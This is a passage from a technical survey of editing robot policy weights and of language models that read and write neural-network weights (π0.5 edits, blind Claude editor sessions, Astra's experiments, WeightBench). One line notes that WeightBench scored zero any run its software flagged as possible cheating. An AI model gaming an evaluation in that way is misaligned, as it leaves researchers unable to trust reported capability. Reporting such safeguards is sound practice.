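Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, had already used the same kind of penalised least squares on a small language model. They ran the model with and without an instruction and wrote the difference into its weights. With ten examples, the model learned to multiply lists of numbers without being told to. It did less well at naming the capitals of countries, getting 47.6% correct compared with 79.0% when it had the instruction. When the group used the method to add new facts, accuracy fell considerably if the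 question had a different form from the examples. A robot edit could have the same weakness, so it needs testing in new situations.

### Results on held-out seeds

In the recorded decisions, the edit removed all 21 early releases. It left unchanged nine decisions in which the policy was correctly carrying the cube and 19 from the banana stage. Abbas and Seraj then tested the edit, without further changes, on 128 held-out seeds with the original instruction. The policy succeeded in 106 episodes, up from 27. With the edit, 81 episodes that had failed succeeded, and two that had succeeded failed.

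A change this large might help just by disturbing the network. The control for this was a random edit that matched the real edit's size and rank in every layer. On 64 of the same seeds, the unedited policy succeeded 13 times, the random edit 9 times and the real edit 50 times, so the direction of the change mattered. The explicit wording succeeded 57 times on these seeds, which is not significantly more than the real edit, so the edit recovered most of the benefit of rewording.

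Surprisingly, most of the effect comes from the image positions. An edit using only the 40 text and state positions left 13 of the 21 early releases, while one using only the 32 image regions, in nine of the layers, left two. This smaller edit raised held-out success from 19 to 102 of 128. It can be stored as 5.3 million numbers, 0.16% of the policy's total, although applying it changes 7.4% of the weights. The image positions in this network can use information from the words, and Abbas and Seraj's working hypothesis is that the action expert gets its information about what to do with the cube from the image positions.

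They had also tried a simpler edit, which pushed the image activations along a direction that distinguished "cube" from "banana" and tracked the wording. It didn't prevent any of the 21 releases. As in the steering experiments, a direction can predict a decision without causing it.

Abbas and Seraj also released a tool that selects the failed decisions by a rule and builds the edit automatically, although a person still has to supply the better wording. On 64 new seeds, it raised success from 8 to 36. The gain was smaller than with the hand-built edits, but it makes it less likely that the result depended on a lucky choice of examples.

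The original edit also helped with two tasks it was not designed for. On 64 held-out seeds per task, the number of successes rose from 22 to 44 for picking up a pair of glasses and from 8 to 36 for putting the cube to the left of the bowl. Successes at putting the cube to the *right* of the bowl stayed at zero in 32 attempts. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the edit strengthens a general signal that the held object is the one to carry, but they haven't tested this, and they didn't predict which tasks would benefit.

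### Where the edit has to go

Abbas and Seraj built the same correction into other parts of the policy, using the same six decisions and explicit wording. The table also includes an edit that an AI editor, working independently, made to the action head, the final matrix that produces the commands. A gate activates this edit only in situations resembling an early release.

| Location of edit | Cube then banana (of 64) | Pick up glasses (of 32) | Cube left of bowl (of 32) |
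|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Vision-language model | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Action expert | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Action head, smallest change | 0 | – | – |
| Action head, gated | 30 | 12 | 1 |

Only the edit to the vision-language model carried over to other tasks. It corrects the reading of the instruction, and the action expert then responds much as it would to the explicit wording. (Adding the action-expert edit on top made the result worse.)

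Edits further downstream had to force the correct movement instead. The action expert scales down the output of each block, so the change there was typically about as large as the original weights. With this edit, the robot closed its gripper at the start of 52% of episodes, before reaching anything.

The smallest change to the action head did even worse. It pushed the gripper towards closing just as strongly when the robot was approaching the banana with its gripper open as when it was about to drop the cube. A minimal change preserves the outputs for inputs at right angles to the keys, but here the action head received similar inputs in two situations that required opposite actions. The gated version avoided most of this problem because its editor had also used examples of decisions that should stay the same.

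### Seven editors working blind

In the main experiment, Abbas and Seraj's Claude Opus session built the edit. To see whether an AI editor could find one without their help, they gave seven fresh Claude Opus sessions one task each. These sessions could inspect and change weights, but they couldn't use gradients, see one another's work or read about the earlier edit. Each session had 96 practice episodes and could test at most two edits, writing down a prediction before each test. It then submitted either an edit or the unedited policy, and Abbas and Seraj tested the submitted edits on 64 held-out seeds.

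Only the editor with the cube-and-banana task passed. It replayed 16 early releases with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and all 16 became holds. From this it concluded, on its own, that the original wording had caused the early releases. Its gated edit changed 1,024 weights in the action head and raised success from 11 to 27, a result that remains significant after correcting for the seven tasks.

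Two other editors submitted edits whose gains could be chance, from 18 to 27 for the glasses and from 8 to 11 for putting a mustard bottle in the left-hand bin. The mustard edit sent the arm toward the left bin in 30 of 32 practice episodes, as intended, but the bottle kept slipping out of the gripper. The other four editors submitted the unedited policy. In one of their tasks, the arm often went for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face instead of a yellow block, and no rewording of the instruction changed this.

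The editor whose task was to stack three cubes tried again with more time. The policy often stacked two cubes, then closed its empty gripper on the air above them. The editor turned a little-used unit in the action expert into a detector that held the gripper open in this situation. Over 32 practice episodes, the policy's decisions to close on air at the stack fell from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 16 to 17. On 64 held-out seeds, successes rose from 35 to 39, which is well within chance. The robot now reached the third cube more often but still couldn't place it reliably.

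### When to edit and when to train

Abbas and Seraj conclude from these results that one should edit the weights if some input already makes the network do the right thing, and train the network if none does. Their other attempts fit this rule. The policy never picked up a flat box, whose long side was wider than the gripper could open. None of the ten edits they tried produced a success, though one made the wrist reach a suitable angle in all 16 episodes instead of nine. Zhang and colleagues' edit to the representation of certain words also fits, because it fixed wording problems in a policy that already had the skill.

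The evidence for the rule is limited. It comes largely from one task with a working instruction and a handful of tasks without one, and no one independently checked how Abbas and Seraj classified the failures. All their results come from one version of π0.5 in simulation. The second half of the rule is probably too strong, since Coelho and Solowjow improved success at three tasks by writing simple corrective movements into the action expert, without a better instruction to copy. Their policies had already been trained in the test simulator, which may have made the improvement easier.

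A robot can also follow a better instruction directly, without a weight edit. Watts and Cui had a language model derive 10 to 20 rewording rules from the results of many phrasings, then applied the rules to each new instruction before passing it to the robot. On 12 held-out tasks, this improved the success of an unmodified π0 by 16% to 27% in relative terms.

Rewording an instruction is easier to inspect and undo than changing 450 million weights. But no fixed set of rewording rules will suit every task. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. A weight edit makes more sense when nobody can control the instruction, or when the edit also improves tasks that use different words, as Abbas and Seraj's did.

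### What a paired test can detect

Abbas and Seraj ran the edited and unedited policies in pairs, using the same random seed for both runs in a pair. A pair in which both succeed or both fail doesn't show which policy is better, so the McNemar test counts only the pairs in which the outcomes differ. If the edit had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, so a split of 81 to 2 is overwhelming evidence that the edit has an effect.

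Matching seeds removed much less of the random variation between runs than one would expect. The unedited policy placed a box of butter correctly in 14 of 16 episodes, but in only 8 of 16 when Abbas and Seraj ran it again with the same seeds. Two runs of one edited policy had different outcomes on 18 of 64 seeds. The figure that about a third of outcomes flip with unchanged weights came from checks like these. One possible cause is that the simulator's graphics hardware doesn't repeat its calculations exactly, and small differences grow while the robot carries out several planned steps without looking again.

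The size of the effect that a test can reliably detect follows from this. If a share q of the n pairs have different outcomes, the smallest difference that a test at the 5% significance level will detect 80% of the time is about

$$d = 2.8\,\sqrt{q/n}$$

With q at 0.3, this is 27 percentage points for 32 pairs, 19 for 64, 14 for 128 and 10 for 256. With 64 pairs, about 19 pairs would differ by chance alone, and at least 15 of those would have to favour the same policy for the result to be significant.

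The limit also applies to Abbas and Seraj's finding that the edit did no detectable harm. They tested each of the 13 tasks that showed no significant change on only 16 or 32 pairs, so they would probably have missed a 15-point drop in success on one of them. The blind editor's edit for the glasses gained 14 points on 64 pairs, which neither establishes nor rules out a benefit.

Most robot studies use fewer trials than this. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 VLA papers that follow the field's usual practice and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. With 20 pairs, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 34 points. *RoboLab* (2026), which introduced the simulator that Abbas and Seraj used, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for comparing policies on individual tasks. According to *Physical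 AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one without pairing takes about 356 trials per policy.

Small studies can still establish large effects. The rise from 3 to 25 successes out of 32 in Abbas and Seraj's first practice run was convincing. But several real-robot tests of combined policies showed gains of only two or three successes in 20 trials, which are compatible with no improvement or even a loss. Abbas and Seraj therefore use 16-episode tests only to decide which edits to test properly.

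An alternative to running more trials is to record how long each success takes, which gives more information than recording only whether the policy succeeded. Arkhangelskiy used completion times to distinguish two pairs of similar policies with 25 to 30 runs per object. Detecting a five-point difference in success rate without timing data would take 600 to 1,500 paired runs.

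## Language models that read and write policy weights

In weight-space programming, a language model reads a network's weights, works out what they do or should do, and writes new ones without gradient-based training. The model chooses the new weights itself, whereas Abbas and Seraj's formula determined every changed weight once someone had supplied a better instruction. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term on 2 November 2026, in a blog post describing eight experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

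*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) lists the very different kinds of access Astra had in these experiments. In three experiments, Astra read raw weights as text, with no tools and no way to run the network. In others it could write Python, and in some of those it could also run the network on practice problems.

### Repairing a car and writing game players

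In one experiment without tools, Astra edited a policy that drives a car in a simulated physics world. The car has to back up before it can jump over an obstacle, and the trained policy failed in all 256 test episodes. Astra received the policy's roughly 172,000 weights and a recording of one failure. In a single reply, it changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%), and the edited policy succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier (2026), who reviews the experiments in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

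Astra also wrote policies for three simplified Atari games, starting from networks whose weights were all zero. It wrote each in one reply, without playing the game. The table compares their average scores over 1,000 episodes with those of networks trained for 500 million steps by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method:

| Game | Written by Astra | Trained with PPO |
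|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Astra's networks beat PPO networks that had trained for only 100 million steps. The large lead in Breakout may reflect how simple a good strategy is: calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Each score comes from a single written network, so a second attempt could score quite differently.

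In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. The edit raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

### How a rule becomes weights

Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* why a language model can write a policy this way. Networks built from relu units can express if-then rules exactly. For a whole number f and a threshold c, two units are enough to test whether f is at least c:

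$$\mathrm{relu}(f-c+1)-\mathrm{relu}(f-c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f\ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold both terms are zero. At the threshold the first term is 1 and the second is still 0. Above it they grow together, so the difference stays at 1. (If f could be 2.5, a test for "at least 3" would give 0.5, so the construction relies on whole numbers.)

One more unit computes the AND of two such tests. If their results are g₁ and g₂, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

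Consider the rule "if f₁ ≥ 3 and f₂ ≥ 2, take action a". Here f₁ could be a robot's remaining battery charge and f₂ the number of parts waiting for delivery. The rule needs four units in the first layer, called u₁ to u₄ below, and one in the second. The output for action a is ten times the AND unit, and a default action b has a constant output of 5. The policy takes the action with the larger output:

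| Part of the network | Calculation | f₁ = 4, f₂ = 2 | f₁ = 5, f₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | relu(f₁ − 2) | 2 | 3 |
| u₂ | relu(f₁ − 3) | 1 | 2 |
| u₃ | relu(f₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| u₄ | relu(f₂ − 2) | 0 | 0 |
| AND unit | relu(u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Output for a | 10 × AND unit | 10 | 0 |
| Output for b | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Action taken | | a | b |

Raising the battery threshold from 3 to 4 means changing the −2 in u₁ to −3 and the −3 in u₂ to −4. This is nearly as easy as editing a program if the editor knows which units belong to which rule. Gross has the language model record that in notes alongside the weights, so that later edits can start from the design rather than the numbers alone.

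### Checking a written policy exactly

Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write policies for three small simulated tasks: crossing a slippery frozen lake, driving a taxi and trading a stock. Each model received the environment's code and a requirement. It returned all the policy network's weights, along with 5 to 20 example states and the action it intended the policy to take in each. Running the network on those examples catches many mistakes in turning the model's rules into weights, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

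For that, Gross used model checking, which computes the probability that a policy meets a requirement instead of estimating it from sample episodes. Once the policy is fixed, each state leads to other states with known probabilities. The probability p(s) of eventually reaching the goal from state s therefore satisfies

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}\Pr\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,p(s')$$

where p is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability 0.8, leaves the agent where it was with probability 0.1 and drops it into a hole with probability 0.1. Then p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p is about 0.89. The model checker solves these equations for every state the policy can reach.

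In all 18 runs, the first network the language model wrote achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. On the frozen lake, that is only 0.822 because the agent sometimes slips whatever it does. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in just 39% of the states but still always completed both jobs, because they never entered the states where their mistakes would have mattered.

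A policy can also choose optimally in almost every state and still always fail. Gross added a safety requirement that, until the taxi has finished both jobs, it must never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One written network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose optimally in only 37.9% of states. The language model was then given a list of the network's wrong choices and edited the weights. The edited network chose optimally in 98.4% of states but met the safety requirement with probability 0. A single wrong choice is enough to cause this if the taxi passes through that state on every trip. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the policy, and all six runs with this requirement ended successfully.

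The guarantee covers only the written requirement. Four of the six taxi policies written for two jobs could also complete a third, but the other two never did. The original check could not have exposed this because it stopped after the second job.

These tasks are also tiny by the standards of robotics, with at most 16,496 states and networks with two layers of 32 units. Even so, 40 of the 95 answers described a network of the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had a row or two too many or too few. Model checking needs an exact description of the environment, which nobody has for a robot that sees through cameras.

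### Adding corrections to π0.5

π0.5 is too large for a language model to read in full. Coelho and Solowjow, at Siemens, gave Claude Opus 5.5 tools to run the policy in a simulator, record its activations and change selected weights. For each recurring failure, the agent looked for a pattern of activations that marked the moment when the robot got stuck.

The agent then needed units it could rewire to add a correction. Of the 73,728 units in the action expert, six were almost never active on the tasks the agent checked. Each repair rewires two of these six, one for each arm, so that they become active in the stuck state and add a corrective movement. The policy hardly used these units before, so the edit overwrites little that matters, but there are only enough of them for three repairs.

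Coelho and Solowjow tried five repairs, one of them on a version of π0.5 that someone had already fine-tuned for the task, where the agent found two similar units. Four reached the final test on new scenes:

| Task | Correction | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | Move the hammer towards the block after a miss | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
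| Press a bell | Lower the gripper | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket (fine-tuned policy) | Shift the gripper as it closes in | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |
| Put a can in a pot | Approach the can lower down | 200 | 38% | 41% | – | – |

The first three gains are well beyond chance, but the gain for the can is not. The fifth repair, for turning a switch, did too poorly in practice to reach the final test. The 37 broken scenes in the basket task deserve some attention, though run-to-run variation may account for some of them.

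The corrections mostly changed only the behavior they targeted. On recorded inputs from the basket task, the typical change to the arm's commands was at least 180 times larger near an object than in any other phase. Missed grasps fell from 84 to 12. But the reported results for each edit cover only the task it was meant to repair, so the edits may have damaged other tasks.

Reversing the three successful edits either removed the gain or made the policy worse than before. Reversing the bell edit reduced successes from 91 to 64 in 100 scenes. Reversing the basket edit made the gripper close about 5 cm short of the object instead of 3 cm, and successes fell from 70 to 34 in 100. The reversed hammer edit pushed the hammer the wrong way and removed the gain. Random edits of the same size had no consistent effect.

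The agent still needed some trial and error to find the right correction. Its first three hammer edits either barely changed the robot's movements or caused new misses.

### Changing what a word means to a robot

Zhang and colleagues, who edited how π0.5 represents certain words, added no new movement at all. The policy converts each word or piece of a word into a row of 2,048 numbers. Astra found words that the policy misread, such as "cooker", "basin" and "fermented", and moved their rows towards those of familiar task words, such as "stove", "bowl" and "wine":

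$$E'_{\text{word}} = (1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{word}} + \alpha\,E_{\text{target}}$$

With α at 1, the policy treats the word exactly like its target. With α at 0.5, the row moves halfway.

Three separate sessions produced this kind of edit, and the three edits raised success on 765 reworded instructions from 86.3% to 88.0%, 89.4% and 92.0%. The best edit changed 65 of the 257,152 rows. When Zhang's group moved the same 65 rows equally far in random directions, success was 85.2%, so the gain depended on the direction of the edit.

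The precise amounts mattered much less. Replacing all 65 rows fully with their targets gave about 90.5%, which is not significantly worse than Astra's careful mixture. Astra's main contribution was to find the list of misread words and their synonyms, since a crude substitution using that list gives most of the improvement.

### Steering a tractor

A language model can also reason about how a weight will affect the machine that the policy controls. Oksanen (2026) tested this in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, using a 253-weight network trained with PPO to steer one tractor. On another tractor, whose steering responded more slowly, the network strayed more than 2 m from the path on 352 of 512 simulated test paths.

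GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had one session to repair the network and another to write a controller into a network of zeros. They had no tools and could submit up to 25 proposals per session. After each valid proposal, they saw how it did on 64 practice paths. The table compares their results with PPO and with pure pursuit, a standard formula that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead:

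| Controller | Failed paths (of 512) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, repair | 0 | 7.8 cm |
| Fable, repair | 1 | 9.0 cm |
| Astra, from zeros | 0 | 4.9 cm |
| Fable, from zeros | 0 | 7.0 cm |
| Pure pursuit | 0 | 7.0 cm |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 0 | 3.4 cm |

Oksanen also ran an evolution strategy, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It did much worse than the language models with the same budget of 25 trials, and its repairs failed on between 1 and 28 paths. Starting from all-zero weights, it failed on every path even after 1,000 trials. Lucky guessing therefore can't explain the language models' results, although the feedback clearly helped them. Fable repaired the trained network in two of ten separate attempts without any simulation.

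The two models approached the repair differently. Astra changed 144 weights and kept much of the trained network. Fable set 227 of the 253 weights to zero and built its own controller from 25 non-zero weights, which it called a "complete hand redesign". Fable's controller steers the tractor well, but it is a new policy that replaces the trained one.

Oksanen also tested how well the models could read a similar trained network by having them predict whether increasing each weight would make the steering more or less stable. Astra was right about all 248 scored weights, and Fable about 227. The controllers the two models wrote then steered a real tractor without anyone having to intervene, with errors of the same order as those of pure pursuit.

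### Scores on a wider range of tasks

Most of these studies report results on a few chosen tasks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) built *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Software limits how often the language model can run each network, so that it can't keep trying edits until one works. Scores range from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit damages other abilities. A 10% drop in those abilities lowers the score by a fifth.

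| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a network from zeros | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Writing is much more reliable than repair. Some repair tasks involve language models, which are far larger than the game networks in the writing tasks, so size probably explains part of the gap. GPT-6.1-sol also skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. All the scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run their software flagged as possible cheating and had not yet reviewed those runs.

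Opus scored 0.49 on impossible edits, about what random guessing would score. These tasks test whether a language model can tell a network with a blocked skill from one that never learned the skill. In Zhang's further robot sessions, Astra withdrew nearly all its edits, but only after seeing them perform poorly. A language model that can test its edits doesn't need to recognise from the weights that a repair can't work.

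### Does the model understand trained weights?

Critics of the MIT post mostly dispute what its results mean rather than the numbers, which anyone can check because Takehi's group released complete logs. Maier argues that Astra designed its own programs for the games and then compiled them into weights, much as in Gross's rule. This takes skill, but it doesn't require understanding trained weights. Maier would also like to see the compiled weights compared with the same program written as ordinary code.

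Toumbourou (2026) supports this view in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*. Claude Fable 5.2 had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a handwritten-digit classifier without fitting them to data. Its design resembled the hand-crafted methods used before deep learning, and Toumbourou found something very similar in a network that Astra had written to play Go.

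Astra's ability to read weights is also less mysterious than it seems. In one MIT experiment, Astra correctly named the games that four small networks had learned to play. The prompt labelled the inputs, for instance as "agent" or "moving objects", and each input belonged to one square of the game's grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn the first layer's weights into a heatmap, which for Breakout shows the paddle as a line along the bottom, though one commenter on the post found the heatmaps less obvious. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model also named three of the games.

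Ahmed (2026) removed such clues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the roughly 125,000 weights of each image classifier, without class names. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images in ten classes, and noticed that their outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals.

Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs, which doesn't change what the network has learned. Opus still found the four vehicle outputs in their new positions, but it named them according to the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. It also described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos. Ahmed concludes that Opus combined "local arithmetic" on the weights with prior knowledge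 of famous datasets.

This shows that a correct label can be weak evidence of understanding, but Ahmed acknowledges that it doesn't refute the MIT results. The study used a different language model, mostly in single runs, and didn't test edits. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be too much for any reader.

A language model can work through the arithmetic of a small network to predict its behaviour. Astra's 248 correct answers about the tractor network are hard to attribute to memory, because they concern how particular numbers affect a particular machine. Network size seems to be a major limit. Oksanen cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

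The car repair is the best evidence of understanding at a larger scale, because those 172,000 weights came from training and Astra could not experiment with them. But Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, which is enough to encode a small program that takes control at the obstacle. Oksanen also cites work by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt trained game policies when asked to repair them. We can't tell from one successful edit whether Astra repaired the original strategy or replaced part of it.

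A similar doubt applies to the π0.5 repairs. The reversed edits confirm Coelho and Solowjow's account of what the *new* connections do, but a unit that detects hovering and pushes the gripper down will work even if nobody knows why the original policy hovers. Zhang's edit reveals more about the trained policy because it identifies the words that the policy misreads.

### A linear program in place of the search

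Another objection is that Astra relied heavily on trial and error. Barry (2026) went through Astra's logs of the language-model repair for *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra took 15 minutes to find a direction u associated with repetition by comparing the model's activations on repetitive and normal text. It then spent about eight hours working out which weights to change along that direction, and by how much.

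Barry saw that this second step has a standard mathematical form. If h is the list of activations entering a layer's weight matrix, Astra's edit adds (v · h)u to the layer's output, where v holds one number for each activation. A good v makes v · h clearly negative when the model is repeating itself and close to zero otherwise. One can therefore look for the v with the smallest total size that does both:

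$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} v\cdot h \le -\delta & \text{on repetitive text}\\ |v\cdot h| \le \varepsilon & \text{on normal text}\end{cases}$$

Suppose h is (2, 1) during repetition and (0, 1) in normal text, with δ at 1 and ε at 0. The normal text forces the second entry of v to be zero, and the repetitive text then requires the first to be −0.5 or lower. The answer is (−0.5, 0), which leaves the weights for the second activation alone. Because the problem is linear, a standard algorithm can find the best v without trying out edits. (With real text no v satisfies every condition, so Barry's version allows violations at a cost.)

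A couple of runs of about a minute each replaced Astra's eight hours:

| Edit | Weights changed | Mathematics test | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The linear program did about as well with an eighth of the changes. But it did only part of the job, because Barry already knew that repetition was the problem and used the two layers Astra had picked.

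Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They show that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering in which the strength of the push depends on the current activations, and they improve the edit by training v. They also find that Astra made an unusually good choice in computing its direction from short texts it wrote for the purpose, which worked substantially better than using the model's own output.

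Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps as Astra. That may well be true, but the result would still be useful because such researchers are scarce. However, it counts against the prediction by Takehi's group that language models will soon optimise networks' weights directly. In the repetition and tractor studies, the language model was good at finding the problem and designing a solution, but conventional algorithms were better at setting the numbers. PPO cut the average error of Astra's tractor controller from 4.9 to 3.1 cm.

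## Where the two properties come apart

Two policies can behave identically and still differ in how easy they are to edit. Suppose someone compiles a short rule list into a ReLU network, shuffles the units and keeps no record of which units implement which rule. The network picks the same action as the list in every situation. A person can correct the list by rewriting a line, but to correct the network they must first find the weights that implement the rule.

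Most ways of combining policies depend only on how the policies behave. (Weight merging is an exception, since shuffling one network's units can ruin the average without changing that network's behaviour.) A policy can therefore be a good component and still be very hard to edit, and the reverse also happens.

### Combining policies that nobody can edit

Adding Q-functions requires only the value that each network assigns to an action, and mixing scores requires only each network's output at every denoising step. Suppose two companies keep the weights of their diffusion policies secret, but their servers return a score for any noisy action and observation. A robot could run a mixture of the two policies using only these scores, but its owner couldn't directly edit either policy without the weights.

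If this robot knocks over a vase, the owner can compare the two scores to see which policy pushed the arm that way, but the scores don't show what is wrong inside that policy. The owner could change the composition, either by giving that policy less weight, which would weaken everything it contributes, or by adding a third policy that steers away from vases.

Haarnoja's group successfully combined stacking and avoidance policies on a physical arm, but this didn't show which weights control, for example, how hard the arm presses.

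### Two rule lists that do not join

A delivery robot might have two rule lists. List A is "if there is an obstacle, stop; otherwise go north". List B is "if the battery is low, dock; otherwise go east". The robot reads a list from the top and follows the first rule that applies.

Both lists are easy to edit. Changing "stop" to "reverse" in list A affects only situations with an obstacle. But placing one list after the other doesn't combine them:

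| Situation | List A | List B | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path, battery fine | North | East | North | East |
| Obstacle, battery fine | Stop | East | Stop | East |
| Clear path, battery low | North | Dock | North | Dock |
| Obstacle, battery low | Stop | Dock | Stop | Dock |

The "otherwise" in the upper list covers every remaining situation, so the lower list has no effect. The robot runs out of power if A is on top and drives into obstacles if B is on top.

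Deleting "otherwise go north" from list A lets list B take over when the path is clear, but then the robot never goes north. Neither list specifies whether going north matters more than going east, or whether a robot with a low battery should stop for an obstacle before docking, so a designer has to decide, however readable the lists are.

Q-functions would supply some of the information missing from a rule list, which gives only the preferred action and not how much would be lost by choosing another. Suppose north is worth 10 and east 9 for the first task, while north is worth 2 and east 8 for the second. East then has the higher total, 17 to 12, and is only 1 worse than north for the first task. Choosing the action with the highest total can still be a mistake if the two tasks later require different routes, as at the fork.

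### Blending two tasks inside π0

A trained network can also contain skills that can be combined, even though it doesn't combine them itself. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) studied a version of π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The model could put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on top of the cabinet, but it failed in all ten trials when told to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet.

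Li built libero-ood, a benchmark of 20 tasks in which the robot has learned to reach both the pick-up and put-down locations, but no demonstration connects the two. π0 succeeded 9% of the time on these tasks.

By changing activations while the policy ran, Li raised this to 83%. For each training task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and recorded the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. Their average over all steps is the task's "text latent", T. To combine two tasks, Li changes the activations h at step i as follows:

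$$h' = h + \big[(1-\alpha)T_1+\alpha T_2\big]-\big[(1-\alpha)T_2+\alpha T_1\big],\qquad \alpha=\min(i/\lambda,\,1)$$

The constant λ sets how long the switch between tasks takes. The added terms simplify to (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂), so this is activation steering with a push that gradually reverses. If one activation averages 0.5 in the first task and 0.1 in the second, the push on it is +0.4 at the start, zero halfway through and −0.4 at the end. This steers the robot toward the first task as it reaches for the cream cheese, then toward the second as it heads for the cabinet.

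To test whether a text latent really carries a task, Li removed the instruction and tried to reconstruct the behaviour without it:

| Input to π0 | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank instruction | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank instruction plus text latent | 94% | 82% | 81% |
| Words decoded from the text latent | 92% | 66% | 98% |

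Adding the text latent restored most of the lost success. For the last row, Li converted an early layer's text latent back into the nearest entries in the model's vocabulary. Most of the resulting instructions were unreadable strings of symbols with a few recognisable words, but π0 usually followed them, so a person can reuse a representation without understanding it.

Much of the gain on libero-ood doesn't require access to the activations. When Li gave π0 the first task's instruction and switched to the second's halfway through the change-over period, success reached 69%. The same method worked far less well on other VLAs, reaching 35% on π0-FAST, 2% on UniVLA and 0% on OpenVLA-OFT. Blending the text latents with a blank instruction reached only 25%, so the new task's instruction still contributes something, even though π0 can rarely complete the task from that instruction alone.

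A person also has to choose the two tasks and the timing. Li normally set λ to the average length of a LIBERO episode, but shortened it to 14 steps for putting the wine bottle in the bowl because the bottle and bowl were close together. In all ten trials of another task, the robot failed to move a bowl from beside the plate to the stove. It kept putting the bowl on the plate, perhaps because the first task's influence was too strong to remove.

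### Object names that stand for places

The skills that Li combined are narrower than their names suggest. In LIBERO's object tasks, the target is always in one of two positions. Li told four VLAs to "pick up the cream cheese" when the target was in the middle and to "pick up the alphabet soup" when it was at the top right, regardless of what the target was. They still succeeded 86% to 99% of the time. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, all four failed every time. The arm went to the old position and put whatever was there in the basket.

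The blended tasks gave the same result. In one, Li put a carton of orange juice in the wine bottle's usual place and moved the bottle to where the cream cheese had been. Given the instructions and text latents for the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old position and picked up the juice. Success averaged 85% over four such tasks.

This agrees with the tests by Grant's group on a real arm, where inserted activations sent the gripper to an object's old position. The 83% on libero-ood therefore measures how well π0 can join remembered movements when the relevant places haven't changed. Blending doesn't correct the link between a name and a place, so the robot still needs an edit or more training to find cream cheese that has moved, and the successful blend doesn't show what to change.

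### Training a policy to recombine its skills

Newer VLAs don't all share π0's difficulty. *Same Scene, Different Task*, published in October 2026, tested four of them on five instructions that also appear in libero-ood, with 150 trials per instruction:

| Policy | Six combinations seen in training | Five new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% |
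| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% |

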